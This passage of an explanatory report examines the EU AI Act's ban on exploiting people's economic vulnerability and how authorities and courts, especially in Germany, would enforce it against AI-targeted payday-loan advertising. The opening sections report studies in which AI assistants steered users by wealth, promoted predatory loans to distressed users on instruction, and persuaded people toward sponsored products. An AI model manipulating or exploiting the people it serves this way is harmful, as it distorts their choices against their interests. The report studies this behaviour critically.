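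Models can also use signs of a user's wealth without a sponsor or an instruction to do so. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments on 13 models acting as personal assistants with access to simulated users' profiles or emails. The users made identical requests for flights, health insurance and PhD programmes, but eight models systematically chose more expensive options for richer users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap was $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

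When the researchers blocked the financial information, the flight gaps in the more capable models largely disappeared, which is good evidence that the models were using the user's economic situation. An authority could run a similar test on a lender's system by hiding data on arrears and checking whether loan offers change. But using the information is only part of exploitation, and here poorer users got the cheaper options. Richer users tended to get more comprehensive insurance, so poorer users may have been worse protected, but Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure anyone's welfare.

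University recommendations come closer to steering poorer users towards worse options. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that the universities the model Mistral recommended for "low-class" profiles had a reputation score 41% lower than those it recommended for "high-class" ones. This could deprive someone of a valuable education. However, a less prestigious university may be easier to afford, and the recommendations do not show what any student decided.

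In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the loan example. They repeated the tests by Wu and colleagues on a largely different set of models, telling an assistant to "promote" three payday lenders and having a simulated user describe financial distress. Ten models with downloadable weights promoted payday lending in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. In the original study, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

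These rates may be too high because Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if it warned against such loans. After reading 30 replies, they put the rate of this error below 2%, but even if they had found no errors in those 30, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

In a real case, the instruction to promote the lenders would be strong evidence of the deployer's objective, and users would give the system information about their hardship by describing it. But every user in this test was in distress, so the results cannot show that distress made the models promote the loans more. No one borrowed money either, so the test did not prove distortion or harm.

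*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence that chatbots change real people's choices. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books had been randomly designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to persuade them. When the chatbot merely placed sponsored books first, the figure was 26.8%, so most of the increase came from the persuasion.

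An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the figure from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. The European Commission recommends transparency as a way for companies to avoid prohibited manipulation, but this result suggests that a lender may need more than a label to prevent distortion.

The participants were not selected for hardship, and they were offered a free e-book rather than a ruinous loan. Those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1 in cash, so there is little sign of harm. To prove a case against a lender, an authority would need records of who saw the advertisement, who borrowed as a result, and how often they rolled over the debt.

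## Who enforces the ban and what other laws cover the same conduct

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Act's rules on penalties took effect only on 2 August 2025, so authorities could not fine anyone under the Act for the first six months. The Commission's Guidelines point out that people affected by a prohibited practice could already ask a national court for an injunction during that time.

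The fine for a breach can now reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lender with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. If 20,000 households had each paid that lender €480 in rollover fees, it would have collected €9.6 million, about a seventh of the maximum fine.

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so a small lender with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million. Under the agreed text that the Council of the European Union sent to Parliament on 13 May 2026, the AI Omnibus gives the same relief to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for lesser breaches. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore still be fined up to €35 million for violating the ban.

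When authorities set the fine, they must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, and whether it was intentional or negligent. A lender that never meant to exploit anyone may therefore pay less.

### Which authority acts

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. Each member state had to designate its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list contained eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. Germany's implementing law followed on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

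Financial supervisors handle some of the enforcement. Article 74(6) of the Act makes them responsible for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use directly in their financial services, unless a member state chooses another authority. An advertising system is not normally high-risk, but Germany went further than the Act required. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) puts the financial supervisor BaFin in charge of any AI system that a supervised company supplies or uses in direct connection with a regulated financial activity.

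The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems under the AI Omnibus:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, with some exceptions, including certain systems of financial institutions;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

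In both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider, and a deployer only if it belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities therefore still supervise a lender that advertises through a social network's targeting system, while the AI Office supervises the network.

The AI Office can probably enforce the bans in Article 5, although the Omnibus does not say so explicitly. The Council's text lets the Office impose fines under Article 99(3) of the Act, which covers only breaches of Article 5. A recital also mentions the prohibitions when it discusses AI systems on large platforms. A company might argue that a prohibition is not one of the "obligations under this Regulation" to which the Omnibus refers, but these provisions make that argument weak.

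A company could more plausibly dispute the size of the fine. The same provision of the Omnibus applies the Act's middle tier of fines, capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, to infringements of "any applicable provision", which literally includes the ban. But that reading would make the reference to Article 99(3) pointless, so the middle tier is better understood as covering provisions that have no tier of their own.

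The Commission's detailed rules for AI Office proceedings do not settle either point, because they concern procedure. They were still a draft on 19 November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The institute broadly supported the provisions on limitation periods and companies' access to the case file, but asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Such protection could matter to an employee who reports how a platform targets people in debt.

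In Germany, responsibility for a single loan advertisement depends on who supplies or runs the AI system behind it:

| Company | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Software firm that sells the targeting system to lenders | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Licensed lender that uses the system to offer its loans | BaFin, if the connection with lending is direct |
| News website that uses its own system to place advertising | Authority named by the federal state |
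| Very large online platform that uses its own targeting system | AI Office |

### How a complaint travels in Germany

Suppose the household with the €400 loan lives in Germany and its lender has a banking licence. The household can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central complaints point. So can a debt charity, because Article 85 of the Act allows complaints from anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules.

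If BaFin is responsible, the Bundesnetzagentur forwards the complaint to it and tells the household. If the case also concerns ethnic discrimination, the Bundesnetzagentur also sends it to the public body that enforces the right to non-discrimination. A household that writes to BaFin directly does not have to file again, because BaFin keeps the complaint and sends the Bundesnetzagentur a copy.

BaFin can then investigate, order the lender to stop, and impose the fine itself. Objections and lawsuits do not suspend its orders, so the lender has to withdraw the advertisement while it contests the decision. If the household complains, Article 85 requires authorities to take the complaint into account in their supervision, but it does not give the household a right to a decision or to compensation.

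The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2025), warned against authorities passing complaints back and forth. It wanted people to be able to keep communicating through the Bundesnetzagentur's portal after their complaint had moved to another authority. The final law requires only that people be told their complaint has moved.

Authorities could pass advertising cases back and forth, because the law does not define a "direct" connection with a financial activity. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, raised this in March 2026. In its opinion, printed in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), it accepted that the connection is direct when a bank assesses a customer's creditworthiness, but found it unclear whether the same is true of internal uses such as risk management. The Bundesrat proposed deleting the word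 "direct", but the final law keeps it.

Targeted advertising falls between these examples because it is aimed at customers but comes before any loan application. BaFin seems the more natural authority when the advertisement links directly to the lender's own application form. If BaFin were not responsible, the Bundesnetzagentur would be, so the uncertainty would delay a case but not leave it without an authority.

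The Bundesrat also asked the government to consider having one authority supervise all the Article 5 bans. Germany kept supervision divided between authorities. In its statement on the new law, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says it monitors prohibited practices in its own areas, while a coordination centre helps the other authorities with difficult decisions and works towards consistent answers.

A staff shortage may be a bigger problem than the division of work. In August 2026, *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported that the federal government planned no additional posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on services and platforms, although the agency had far fewer staff than it was calculated to need. Breaches of point (b) are among the more laborious to prove, so an overstretched authority has a reason to start with easier cases.

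### What an authority must prove

The authority has to prove all four conditions of the ban, and the company holds the best evidence for most of them. The system's settings and training data can show whether it selects people in arrears. Companies often test several versions of an advertisement on different audiences, and the results could show how much more strongly people in arrears responded. Repayment records show the harm.

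The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019 lets authorities demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice, and obtain product samples under a false identity. Germany's law also lets them inspect and take samples remotely, for example through a programming interface. BaFin could therefore create two test customers who differ only in whether they are behind on rent, and compare the offers they receive.

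The AI Office has similar powers, and the Omnibus lists several of them. The Office can question staff, copy records, seal premises, and order a company to explain its system or preserve data. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

These powers help only if the records exist. The Act requires logs and detailed technical documentation for high-risk systems, and it gives authorities special access to those systems' training data and, under stricter conditions, their source code. It does not require such records for ordinary advertising systems. If a lender deletes its targeting data every month, an authority may have little more than the advertisement and the borrowers' accounts of what happened.

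### Cases and private lawsuits

The predatory loan, the more expensive insurance and the extremist chatbot in the Guidelines are illustrations, not decided cases. Several websites report fines under the AI Act without citing an official decision, and these reports deserve little trust. Fines from the AI Office will be easy to check because the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

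A decision by the AI Office could also lead fairly directly to an authoritative interpretation of the ban, because the company would challenge the decision in the EU's own courts. Those courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A dispute over a national authority's fine reaches them only if a national court refers a question.

Private lawsuits could clarify the ban before any authority acts. Bello y Villarino's paper on civil remedies presents them as a source of regulatory guidance as well as a means of enforcement. If the lender sues the household for the unpaid €400, the household could argue that the loan is void because it resulted from a prohibited practice. The judge might then have to decide whether people behind on rent are in a "specific social or economic situation", and could refer that question to the Court of Justice.

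Under German law, a contract that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the prohibition implies otherwise. But German courts often uphold a contract if the prohibition binds only one party, as the AI Act's ban does. The household would have to argue that the ban cannot achieve its purpose if the lender may still collect the debt.

Consumer organisations can also sue. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws they can enforce through representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many consumers. The Omnibus made that article applicable from 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force. A representative action can combine thousands of €480 losses that would each be too small to justify a lawsuit.

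Private cases probably won't come quickly. Claimants cannot inspect a lender's premises or demand its training data, as an authority can. A lender that fears an unfavourable precedent can settle. Consumers also have easier claims under other laws, and a judge who can decide a case under one of those laws does not need to interpret the ban.

### The same advertisement under other laws

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the most obvious alternative because it doesn't require significant harm. The advertisement only has to be unfair and likely to affect consumers' decisions. A practice is also more likely to count as aggressive if the trader exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Rent arrears with an eviction notice might qualify. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune, which helps a lender whose system found these people by learning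 from clicks.

Since 20 November 2026, lenders have also had to comply with national rules based on the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Credit advertising must be fair and clear, must warn that borrowing costs money, and must not suggest that a loan will improve the consumer's financial situation. Lenders must also assess whether an applicant can repay, and may lend only if the assessment shows that repayment is likely. The household with €900 a month and unpaid rent would probably fail. The directive protects all consumers, vulnerable or not, but its advertising rules focus on what an advertisement says, while the problem here is largely who the system shows it to.

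Data protection law deals with that choice more directly. The lender needs a legal basis to infer that someone is behind on rent and to use that inference for advertising. The household can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the lender must then stop. The household can also request a copy of its data, which might provide evidence for a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation's stricter rules for sensitive data cover ethnic origin, religion and health, but not poverty.

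The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. It bars online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on those sensitive categories of data, such as religion, but does not stop them from using signs of debt. Very large platforms must keep a public archive of their advertisements, including the main targeting criteria, and a debt charity could search it for the lender's campaigns. These platforms must also assess the risks their systems create. Under the Council's text, these assessments are the starting point for examining AI systems on such platforms, but a recital says authorities may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

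Discrimination law helps claimants if the targeting particularly affects an ethnic minority. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to goods and services, and it covers neutral criteria, such as a postcode, that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Claimants would not have to prove that the advertisement distorted anyone's behaviour. Poverty is not a protected ground in the EU's equality directives, but some countries go further. Since 2016, France has banned discrimination based on vulnerability due to a person's economic situation.

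The AI Act itself will regulate the next step, the lender's decision on the loan. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Neither the postponement nor this exemption affects the ban, so a credit-scoring system that exploits hardship is already illegal, regardless of when it reached the market.

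The proposed Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to publication. For now, the 2005 directive governs the advertisement.

### What the ban adds

For an ordinary borrower, these laws together cover most of the conduct that the ban covers, often with less to prove. The ban matters more for people whom consumer law does not protect. A self-employed courier who takes the €400 loan to repair a delivery van is not acting as a consumer, so neither the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive nor the Consumer Credit Directive applies. Point (b) can still apply, because the courier is a natural person who may be in a specific economic situation.

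The ban also applies where nobody is selling anything, as with the chatbot that pushes migrants towards violence. It would cover a job centre whose AI system used people's fear of losing their income to pressure them into giving up benefits they were entitled to. In Germany, an authority could order the job centre to stop but could not fine it, because the implementing law exempts public bodies from fines.

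Most importantly for the loan market, the ban applies to the company that sells the system. Consumer law mainly concerns how traders treat consumers, and a software firm may never deal with a borrower. Under point (b), the firm breaks the law as soon as it markets a system that meets the four conditions, even if no household has yet seen an advertisement. An authority can then order the firm to withdraw the system instead of pursuing each lender that bought it.
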